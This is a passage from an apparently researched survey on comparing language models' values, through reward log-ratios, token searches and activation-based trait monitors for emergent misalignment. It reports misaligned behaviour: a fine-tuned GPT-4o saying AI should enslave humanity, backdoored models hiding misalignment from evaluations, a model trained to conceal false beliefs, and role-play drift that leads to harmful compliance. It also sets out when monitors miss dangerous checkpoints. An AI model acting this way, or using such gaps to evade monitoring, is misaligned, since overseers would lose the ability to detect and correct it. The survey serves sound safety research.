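The models' vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that neither model would ever write as an answer, such as scraps of computer code. Their probabilities are tiny, but the ratio of two tiny numbers can be huge. If the first model gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.05 and the second gives it 0.40, the log-ratio is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. If the first model gives a code fragment a probability of one in a trillion and the second gives it one in a billion, the log-ratio is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. A ranking by raw log-ratio would therefore put the code fragment far above "Freedom".

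Christian and colleagues therefore multiply each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With $p$ for the first model's probability and $q$ for the second's, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

For "Freedom" this is $0.225 \times 2.08$, or about 0.47. For the code fragment it is about 0.000000003.

Weighting by $q$ alone would give each token's term in the KL sum, but a word that rises from 0.05 to 0.40 would score 0.83, while one that falls from 0.40 to 0.05 would score only −0.10. Weighting by the mixture gives gains and losses equal size, here 0.47 and −0.47, and swapping the two models flips every sign. However, the weighted score is no longer the reward from the derivation, because training the first model on it would not produce the second.

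### A test with a known answer

To check the score, Christian and colleagues made a known change to a model. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the best thing ever with one of ten words from a published list of authority words: respect, authority, tradition, honor, obedience, permission, hierarchy, leadership, duty and compliance. The training set had 360 question–answer pairs, and they held out nine phrasings of the question for testing. They then tried eight ways of scoring the difference between the original and altered models.

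When the test prompts used the same chat format as the training data, the mixture-weighted score and three of its rivals put all ten words in the top ten. Without the matching format, the mixture-weighted score tied for best with weighting by $q$ alone. Christian and colleagues preferred the mixture-weighted score because it treats the two models symmetrically. It also gave near-zero scores to the other moral categories they checked, such as care and fairness.

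This was an easy test, because after 50 passes over the training data the model answered every held-out question with one of the ten words. The test shows that the score detects a change in one-word answers, but not that the altered model had become more deferential to authority when, say, advising an employee about a dishonest boss.

### Freedom and love

In an exhaustive token search, a researcher scores every token in the vocabulary as an answer to one question and examines the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for reward models, which imitate human judgements during post-training. The researchers asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the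 one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

The 2026 work runs the same search on the implicit reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, using the assistant version of each. Of the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" ranks first, with a score of 0.50, and "Love" ranks second to last, at −0.39. The last token is a pair of asterisks, the code for bold type, so the largest difference between the models is that Gemma tends to put its answer in bold. The negative score for "Love" means only that Llama gives the word less probability than Gemma does, not that Llama gives it a low rating.

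Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pairing of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. Because models in a family share much of their training, these results are closer to one comparison of two families, repeated at different sizes, than to 21 independent results. The gap mostly grew with size, but it would also grow if larger models put more of their probability on their most likely answer.

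The shared vocabulary can also make models appear to have preferences they don't have. The sixth-highest token on Llama's side is "Friend", which doesn't fit well with a contrast between freedom and love. It probably appears because Llama splits "Friendship" into two tokens, while Gemma, whose vocabulary is about twice as large, may have it as a single token. The apparent preference would then reflect only how the two models split words into tokens. Comparing a trained model with its own base model usually avoids this problem, because post-training rarely changes the vocabulary.

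### From two words to two categories

Two words are weak evidence for a difference in values, so Christian and colleagues also used word lists that psychologists have compiled and validated. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("family", "friendship", "love"). They had ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, score these words as answers to 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

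For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effects were of medium size, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. However, communion words outnumbered agency words on average among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both groups. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

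The reversal is the most convincing part of this evidence because it rules out the possibility that Llama-based models merely score agency words higher whatever the question. Christian and colleagues had earlier found a similar bias toward common words, which most reward models score higher whether the question asks for the best thing or the worst.

A second list, of moral words, did less well on this check. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing, and loyalty and sanctity words also showed the same pattern under both questions. Only care words clearly reversed. The results for authority, loyalty and sanctity could therefore reflect how readily each model family produces the words rather than what it values.

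The split between agency and communion also appears in the underlying language models. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave them as answers, and found the same pattern, including the reversal, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. At least part of the difference therefore existed before post-training. If a Llama model and a Gemma model both moved back toward their base models, they would be returning to different starting points.

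### How much preference data removes the difference

A reward model begins as a language model, which developers then train on pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked. If only the rankings mattered, two reward models trained on the same pairs should end up agreeing. Christian and colleagues tested this by training reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and ran an exhaustive token search on each.

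With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then stopped narrowing without closing. The models had moved toward each other, with the Gemma-based one raising its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowering them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

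Christian and colleagues then varied the amount of data, using 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different collection. The source made little difference, but the amount mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma.

Two results suggest that this figure does not apply generally. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and their gap with both other families remained after 100,000 pairs. During training on the 77,000 pairs, the gap seemed to widen. Two existing reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, also still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

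The training runs measure the gap for three pairs of families. With the most data, only the gap between Llama and Gemma largely closed. That supports the title's claim of inheritance, although more data might close the other two. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) support the claim with a quite different method in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They asked models what to say to someone whose cake or poem was bad, and estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. Across eight training runs, the choice of starting model appeared to matter more than the feedback data or the training algorithm. Their starting models were already instruction-tuned, so that result alone cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of earlier post-training.

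### What the comparison leaves out

If two reward models learn from the same judgements and still rank words differently, they cannot both represent the judges faithfully. The scores do not show which one is closer, because they compare models only with each other. The earlier work by Christian and colleagues also compared models with people, using 1.8 million choices by 12,515 visitors to a website that asks which of two things they rank higher. On average, a reward model and the visitors put a pair of items in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with about 78% for two reward models. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that reward models differ from people in some of the same ways, which comparisons between models cannot reveal. Elle also found in *Reward Model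 Perspectives* that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly.

Relying on one-word answers is another limitation, because "freedom" might mean free markets or freedom from hunger, and most questions about values have no one-word answer. Log-ratios are also sensitive to wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained ordinary and implicit reward models on the same data and tested them on paraphrased and translated responses. The implicit ones were usually less accurate. Training that raises the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of another with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. A high score for "freedom" is therefore weak evidence of a high score for "liberty", which is a good reason to use a list of words, although a list is still only a stand-in for a value.

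Researchers can also compare two models on ordinary text, without asking them a question. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs a fine-tuned model and the model it started from over random web pages. At each position it records the 100 tokens whose logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) rose most after fine-tuning, then counts which tokens appear most often. Unlike the mixture-weighted score, this method keeps improbable tokens, on the assumption that noise will not repeatedly favour the same ones. It can therefore find changes too faint to appear in the model's writing. Both models must share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

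Kocher and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold, and then hide, 52 false beliefs about what reward models like, such as chocolate in every recipe. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, and related to at least a third of the beliefs. Text in other languages revealed more beliefs, including one about colour words in Spanish. But Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without the list would learn from "Kotlin" that training had changed something about Kotlin, but would still have to question the model to find out whether it now favoured or avoided certain Kotlin code.

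## How are shifts in a model's activations used to detect changes of character?

KL divergence and log-ratios compare models by the text they would write. A researcher who has a model's weights can also compare its activations, the numbers it computes while producing that text. Running some prompts through every checkpoint and reading the activations takes much less work than generating and grading answers, so developers could use it to watch for problems during training. But a shift in the activations is hard to interpret, because almost any training causes one.

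### Traits as directions

A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. In a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the list has roughly 4,000 entries, so it marks a point in a space of roughly 4,000 dimensions. Given the same prompt, a fine-tuned model usually produces a somewhat different point than its base model does.

Work on trait directions assumes that each trait corresponds to a single direction in the model's activation space. Moving along the honesty direction, for example, should make a model more honest whatever the topic. The main evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it writes. This often, but by no means always, strengthens the trait.

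### Extracting a direction

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extracted directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction from people), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. For each trait, they took four steps:

1. They wrote five system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the conversation) asking for the trait and five asking for its opposite. One prompt for power-seeking tells the model to maximize its own influence, and one against it tells the model to welcome limits on its behaviour.
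2. They paired every system prompt with the same 30 questions, such as whether it is ever okay to lie. This gave 150 combinations for the trait and 150 against it.
3. At one chosen layer, they recorded the activations at the last token before the model would start its answer.
4. They averaged the activations on each side, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1.

If $\bar{\mathbf h}^+$ and $\bar{\mathbf h}^-$ are the two averages, the direction for trait $t$ is

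$$\mathbf{d}_t = \frac{\bar{\mathbf h}^+ - \bar{\mathbf h}^-}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf h}^+ - \bar{\mathbf h}^- \rVert}$$

Both sides contain the same questions, so the topics mostly cancel and the effect of the system prompts remains. The result is the difference between telling a model to seek power and telling it not to, so the method assumes that a model that became power-seeking through training has similar activations to one following an instruction to seek power.

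*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) averages the activations over the tokens of each answer the model writes, then compares answers that show the trait with answers that do not. Using the model's own answers ties the resulting direction more closely to behaviour, but it takes longer and requires a model that will write both kinds of answer.

Nghiem and colleagues used steering to choose the layer. A second model judged whether steering had changed the answers in the intended direction, on a scale where about 0.5 means no effect. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.69, but Mistral 7B scored only 0.52, and its 95% interval included 0.5. The directions also depend on how the system prompts are worded. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all the prompts, the new directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the old ones, where 1 would mean identical. The lowest was 0.65, for power-seeking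 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Projecting a checkpoint onto the directions

To measure a checkpoint, Nghiem and colleagues run 115 ordinary prompts through it, on subjects such as neural networks, loneliness and favourite music. None of the prompts mentions the traits. They average the activations over the prompts to get $\bar{\mathbf h}^{(k)}$ for checkpoint $k$, and the projection of this average onto a trait's direction is the reading for that trait. The drift is the reading minus that of the starting model (checkpoint 0), which is the same as projecting the difference between the two averages:

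$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \mathbf d_t \cdot \big(\bar{\mathbf h}^{(k)} - \bar{\mathbf h}^{(0)}\big)$$

The seven differences $\Delta s_t^{(k)}$ together form the drift vector.

An invented example with three-number activations and two traits shows the arithmetic. Suppose that prompts for harmlessness give an average activation of $(5, 1, 2)$ and prompts against it give $(2, 5, 2)$. The difference is $(3, -4, 0)$, which has length 5, so the harmlessness direction is $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$. Suppose the same steps give $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ for power-seeking. If fine-tuning moves the average activation from $(4, 2, 4)$ to $(3, 3, 4)$, the readings are:

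| | Before | After | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.8 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Power-seeking | 4.4 | 5.0 | +0.6 |

The drift vector is $(-1.4, 0.6)$. Typical activations are about 80 times larger in some models than in others, so Nghiem and colleagues divide each drift vector by the length of the starting activation before they compare models. Here that length is 6, which gives $(-0.23, 0.10)$.

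The two directions in the example overlap, with a cosine of −0.48. A one-unit shift directly opposite the harmlessness direction would therefore raise the power-seeking reading by 0.48, even if nothing specific to power-seeking had changed. The real directions overlap in a similar way, with an average cosine between desirable and undesirable traits of −0.20 to −0.45, depending on the model. A shift along $(-0.64, -0.48, 0.36)$ would change neither reading because it is perpendicular to both directions. With seven directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, a model's activations can shift a long way without changing any of the readings.

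### Emergent misalignment

Most monitoring of this kind looks for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it broadly harmful. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found it after fine-tuning models to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia (2026), their fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humanity.

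The size of the effect varies a lot. Kaplan (2026) recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the same insecure code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational. A later study of nine open models found misaligned answers only 0.68% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% without it. The topic of the training data also matters. Qwen 2.5 models were mostly unaffected by insecure code but became misaligned after training on bad medical advice.

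*Where is the Mind?* explains why researchers expect emergent misalignment to appear along trait directions. Adding a persona vector to a model's activations can induce the misalignment, and subtracting the vector can suppress it. The proposed explanation is that training can fit the harmful examples faster by shifting the model's whole character than by teaching it one narrow behaviour. If so, misalignment should appear as movement along a few directions that researchers can find before training starts.

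### Predicting misalignment from seven readings

Nghiem and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. All four starting models were instruction-tuned, though they call them "base" models, so the readings don't measure distance from a true base model.

They fine-tuned each model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each run used 1,000 examples and produced 13 checkpoints. They built the monitor using four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school maths, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the assistant goes along with a few harmful requests. They tested it on three others: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations.

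To find out which checkpoints were misaligned, the researchers asked each one 72 open-ended questions (in one, the user offers to grant the model a wish) and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 100. They counted an answer below 30 as misaligned and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned (at least five if all 72 were usable). For each model, they then trained a separate random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, to predict the percentage of misaligned answers from the seven readings.

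The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs, of which 217 checkpoints were dangerous. The monitor missed four of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised a false alarm on five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the final checkpoints and labelled the same ones dangerous as GPT-4o had.

These results are very good, but the test was easier than it sounds. The number sequences did not make any of the models misaligned, so every dangerous checkpoint came from bad financial or professional advice, and the monitor had already been trained on bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical advice out of training and tested on it, the monitors for Qwen and Gemma missed every dangerous checkpoint and the one for Llama missed 85%. They later built a monitor with no advice data at all,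 and it missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs, but it missed 68% when they also removed stories that endorse reckless sports from its training data. The monitor probably needs a fair number of clearly misaligned checkpoints in its training data before it can recognize new ones, whatever their topic.

### Seven traits against simpler measures

Nghiem and colleagues built similar monitors from other measurements of the same checkpoints:

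| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the weight change, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Seven directions along which activations varied most | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Length of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality | 36.9% | – |
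| Seven random directions | 43.9% | – |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the weight change, single number | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The size of the weight change is the measure that needs the least work, because it requires no prompts. If $\Delta W$ is the table of changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, its size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_{ij})^2}$$

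The overall size of the weight change was close to useless for detecting changes of character, probably because learning school maths changes weights too. Measuring the size separately for each layer helped a good deal. The direction of the weight change may hold more information than its size, and Kaplan mentions preliminary evidence that researchers can use it to detect emergent misalignment.

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the balance between misses and false alarms differs from monitor to monitor. With a random forest, the "evil" vector produced only 8.4% false alarms but missed 14.7% of dangerous checkpoints. The chance that a monitor ranks a random dangerous checkpoint above a random safe one does not depend on the alarm threshold. It was 98.9% for the seven traits, 95.9% for the length of the activation shift, 93.9% for the "evil" vector and about 76% for both training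 loss and the single-number weight change. On this measure, how far the activations had moved overall was a slightly better signal than how far they had moved toward "evil".

The poor results for unrelated and random directions show that the choice of traits matters, but the monitor does not need all seven. It made the same decisions with only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility, and with honesty alone it missed 2.8%. The ranking of traits by usefulness also showed almost no agreement between models. A correct alarm is therefore weak evidence about which trait changed, and Nghiem and colleagues advise against treating the seven directions as separate trait tests.

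### Large shifts that do no harm

Most of the drift in these experiments followed a single axis, which accounted for 78.6% of the variation between runs. Movement along it mainly meant lower readings for harmlessness and helpfulness and a higher one for power-seeking. Such movement is not necessarily a sign of danger, because in Llama and Gemma, training on school maths moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, only less far. Distance can also mislead, since two Llama runs ended equally far along the axis, one with 4.0% misaligned answers and the other with 29.2%. Their readings on the seven separate traits did differ, which explains why the full monitor does better than the axis alone.

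To separate harm from other change, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious version of the reckless sports stories, using the same prompts. They then fine-tuned each of the four models three times on each version. The models gave misaligned answers between 7.4% and 26.4% of the time after training on the reckless stories, and less than 0.5% of the time after training on the safe ones. Yet the safe stories produced 72% as much drift as the reckless ones in Llama, and 65% as much in Qwen. The monitor performed well overall, with 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints missed and 0.9% false alarms, but it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints for Qwen.

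Kaplan found an even larger harmless shift when he ran Nghiem and colleagues' code on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. He fine-tuned it on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers. Training on correct answers alone did not make the model's answers more self-interested, but it shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as including harmful answers shifted it further. Someone who compared only the original and the fine-tuned model could easily have mistaken this for a dangerous change.

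With the correct-advice model as the reference, the same reading rose roughly in proportion to the share of harmful training answers, reaching 20% of its full shift when a quarter were harmful, 49% at half and 71% at three-quarters. Self-interested answers increased at a similar rate when the model answered directly, but when it reasoned first, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training answers were harmful. Measuring the activations therefore revealed a change that testing the model in its usual reasoning mode would have missed. Small differences are still hard to interpret, because two training runs on the same data with different random seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits.

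*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) is more relevant to detecting a return toward the base model, because it measures activation shifts from a true base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. It compares 24 versions of that model, each fine-tuned to show a different trait. About half the length of each shift lay along one direction that all 24 shared, which seems to reflect fine-tuning itself. Even with this shared part removed, versions with opposite behaviour had not moved in opposite directions. If later training moved a model back along the shared direction, its activations would become more like the base model's, but that alone would not show that any particular value had returned.

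### Where the monitor fails

The monitor gives little advance warning. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, four triggered the alarm before the model crossed the 6% threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. The median warning time was zero steps. In practice, developers can use the monitor to choose which checkpoints need a proper behavioural test.

A monitor's accuracy also depends heavily on how the model was trained. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their LoRA-based monitors to full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, the share of dangerous checkpoints they missed rose to 21.7%. The readings still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones fairly well, but the alarm threshold was too high. With LoRA the drift built up over about 60 steps, whereas with full fine-tuning it levelled off within 10. Applying a monitor to a different model can cause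 even more misses. One built on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though it missed none for Microsoft's Phi-4, which is the same size. Long runs on neutral data also increase the drift, so a monitor for them has to account for the number of training steps.

The monitor does not work if the starting model is already misaligned. In this test, it never raised an alarm at any threshold. This is partly because drift is defined as zero at the first checkpoint, even if that checkpoint is misaligned. Rebuilding the monitor with data from misaligned starting models did not fix the problem, because it then flagged every checkpoint at thresholds up to 15%.

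Nghiem and colleagues did not test models that hide their behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which models were misaligned only when a prompt contained certain keywords or resembled the training data. Mixing in harmless data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, hid the misalignment from general evaluations without removing it. Averaging activations over 115 neutral prompts could also miss such a model, because those prompts may not trigger the misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues also studied only supervised fine-tuning, leaving open whether the same pattern appears in reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of post-training.

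### Traits a model expresses, suppresses or resists

How much a clear change in projection affects behaviour depends on the trait. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, along the directions for 53 traits. A judge model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed each trait, with and without steering. They call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10, which suggests that the model has the trait but normally suppresses it. An intractable trait starts below 70 and barely responds to steering, or yields no usable direction.

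In Qwen3-8B, 24 traits were natural, 28 were steerable and one was intractable. Natural traits included trustworthiness, patience and all nine traits listed as useful for agents, such as resourcefulness. The most steerable traits were largely ones that developers train against or at least do not encourage, such as hyperbole, impoliteness and making up facts.

At full strength, steering toward hyperbole raised Qwen3-8B's hyperbole score by 42 points on average, while steering toward respectfulness lowered its respectfulness score by about 2. In gpt-oss-20b, steering toward humour made the answers 27 points *less* humorous. Steering differs from training, but these results suggest that a rise in the reading for respectfulness may have no visible effect, while a similar rise for hyperbole could change the model's answers a lot. Adding the readings into one total distance would treat the two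 rises as equally important.

Combinations of traits are even harder to predict. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward two traits at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, all made up of two steerable traits, each trait was more than 20 points weaker than when steered alone. "Evil" with "sarcastic" was one such pair. A model could therefore have high readings on two suppressed traits and show neither clearly.

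A profile may lack measurements for some traits. The usual method could not produce an "evil" direction for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples. Zeng and colleagues obtained one from a fine-tuned variant, and it also affected the original model. The failure to extract a direction therefore did not mean that the model lacked one, and a missing measurement should not be treated as zero. Nghiem and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the activations before the model writes anything. But if the model is about to refuse, the resulting direction may partly represent refusal instead of the trait.

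The audit also has weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues did not compare their directions with random ones of the same length, so some of the effects may come from the disturbance itself rather than its direction. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, graded its own answers in half of the experiment. Even when a direction works, others may work equally well, so a trait may not have a single direction.

### Misalignment and distance from people

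Detecting misalignment is different from measuring how much a model differs from people. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor predicts only the share of answers that GPT-4o would grade as misaligned. If training made a model more religious or more pessimistic without making it harmful, a good monitor of this kind would not flag the change, even if the model had moved well away from the average person.

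Trait directions have no human reference point either. Prompts define their two ends, and one of the prompts against power-seeking describes the model as "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight", which is true of very few people. A model that became slightly less deferential might therefore move closer to the average person while its reading moved toward the undesirable end. The Assistant Axis, a direction that separates a model's default assistant from the other characters it can play, has the same limitation. Researchers could run text written by people through a model and project the activations onto any of these directions, but this would measure how the model represents those people, which may differ from what the people value.

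## Which character and value directions already exist in the base model?

To measure how far a trained model is from its base model on honesty, for example, a researcher has to project both models onto the same direction. The comparison is meaningful only if both models represent honesty along that direction, and if the direction tracks honesty itself rather than something that often accompanies it. If the base model represented honesty along a perpendicular direction, its projection would measure something else, and subtracting it from the trained model's projection would give a meaningless number.

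The evidence for shared directions is fairly good. The evidence that their labels are right is a lot worse.

### Trait directions in early pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* follows four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints from OLMo-3 7B's pretraining. Base models aren't trained to follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex in the third person, for example as someone who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. A second model judged the continuations, and the researchers kept only coherent ones that showed the intended trait or its opposite. They then computed the trait's direction from these two groups in the usual way.

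Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, since the method only works once the model can write coherent text. Steering toward evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Directions from very early checkpoints could also steer the finished assistant. Most of these results held in a second model, Apertus 8B, but its directions for evil from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the assistant.

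However, a direction that steers an assistant toward evil can still be a poor measure of how evil the assistant is. The earliest directions worked for steering even though their cosine with the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. That is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016. But it means that 91% of an early direction's squared length ($1 - 0.3^2$) is perpendicular to the final direction.

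The kind of evil in the continuations also changed, as harm for pleasure became more common early in pretraining. Both the cosine with the final direction and the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints rose during pretraining, so the last base checkpoint is probably the best source for the direction.

### Persona space and the Assistant Axis

If post-training mostly selects a character that the base model could already play, as the persona selection model proposes, whole characters should also have similar positions in both models. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped these positions. They had the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle and a hive. With five system prompts and 240 questions, each role produced 1,200 answers. They discarded answers in which the model did not take on the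 role and averaged the activations over the rest, which gave a point for each role. (A role got two points if the model sometimes played it fully and sometimes kept its identity as an AI.)

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical or bohemian characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles' scores on this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components were less similar across models, and Gemma's third was almost unrelated to the third in the other two models. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end of the first component but well inside the range of roles on the next nine.

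This suggested a simpler direction, the Assistant Axis:

$$\mathbf a = \bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf r_i$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\mathbf r_i$ is the point for the $i$-th fully played role. A high reading on this axis means the model is behaving much like its default assistant.

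Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained Gemma 2 27B's answers through its public base model, recomputed the components and found them nearly identical to the post-trained model's. Both models were processing the same text, in which the post-trained model had already played the roles. The result therefore shows that the base model's activations separate a bard's answer from a consultant's in much the same way, but not which characters the base model would write on its own, or how often.

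Steering the base model is a better test because it uses text the base model writes. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the base versions, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions for each opening and steering strength. When the models were steered toward the Assistant, more of the speakers in the completions were therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer had a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful more often. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and curious.

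The axis therefore already meant roughly "helpful professional" before post-training created the assistant. Lu and colleagues think post-training added other associations, such as being an AI. This supports the first condition but casts doubt on the second, because a reading halfway along the axis may correspond to a kindly human consultant in the base model and a helpful language model in the trained one.

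Persona space also leaves out most of what varies in a model's activations. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, its components accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation, depending on the model. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the text, but some may concern values.

### Drift along the axis in conversation

A model's position on the Assistant Axis can change during a conversation, without any training. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. The three models tested stayed close to their default in coding and writing conversations. They drifted well away from it when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or pressed them on whether AI could be self-aware. The pattern was the same with three different models playing the user.

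The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, rather than sliding gradually as the word "drift" suggests. The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous answer. In one conversation, a few requests for practical explanations brought a model back to its usual range after it had been playing an insider trader. Measuring the effects of training therefore requires giving both checkpoints the same prompts. Otherwise, a difference between a conversation about grief and one about Python could easily be mistaken for a difference between models.

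The drift has consequences. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues had a model play a role for one turn and then asked it for something harmful, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. They could also reduce harm by putting a floor under the reading, a method they call activation capping:

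$$\mathbf h \leftarrow \mathbf h - \mathbf v \cdot \min(\langle \mathbf h, \mathbf v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

If the reading $\langle \mathbf h, \mathbf v\rangle$ along the axis $\mathbf v$ falls below the floor $\tau$, capping adds just enough of $\mathbf v$ to raise it to $\tau$. Otherwise it changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious role, without lowering scores on four tests of general ability.

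But distance from the Assistant doesn't measure bad values. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, yet the model complied with harmful requests more often when playing the demon.

### Moral foundations before and after post-training

Characters combine many traits, so a closer test for values is whether the base model has directions for particular moral concerns. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides these concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for all five in seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They built the directions from about 200 short scenarios per foundation and a comparison set in which someone only breaks a social convention.

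They then ran Reddit posts through the models. Human annotators had already labelled the posts with the foundation they express, and the question was whether posts about, say, loyalty got higher readings on the loyalty direction than the comparison set did. The measure of separation is

$$\widetilde W_1 = \frac{W_1}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

where $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance by which one would have to shift one group's readings to make them match the other's, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is their standard deviation. If the two groups have the same spread and shape, $\widetilde W_1$ is simply the gap between their averages in standard deviations.

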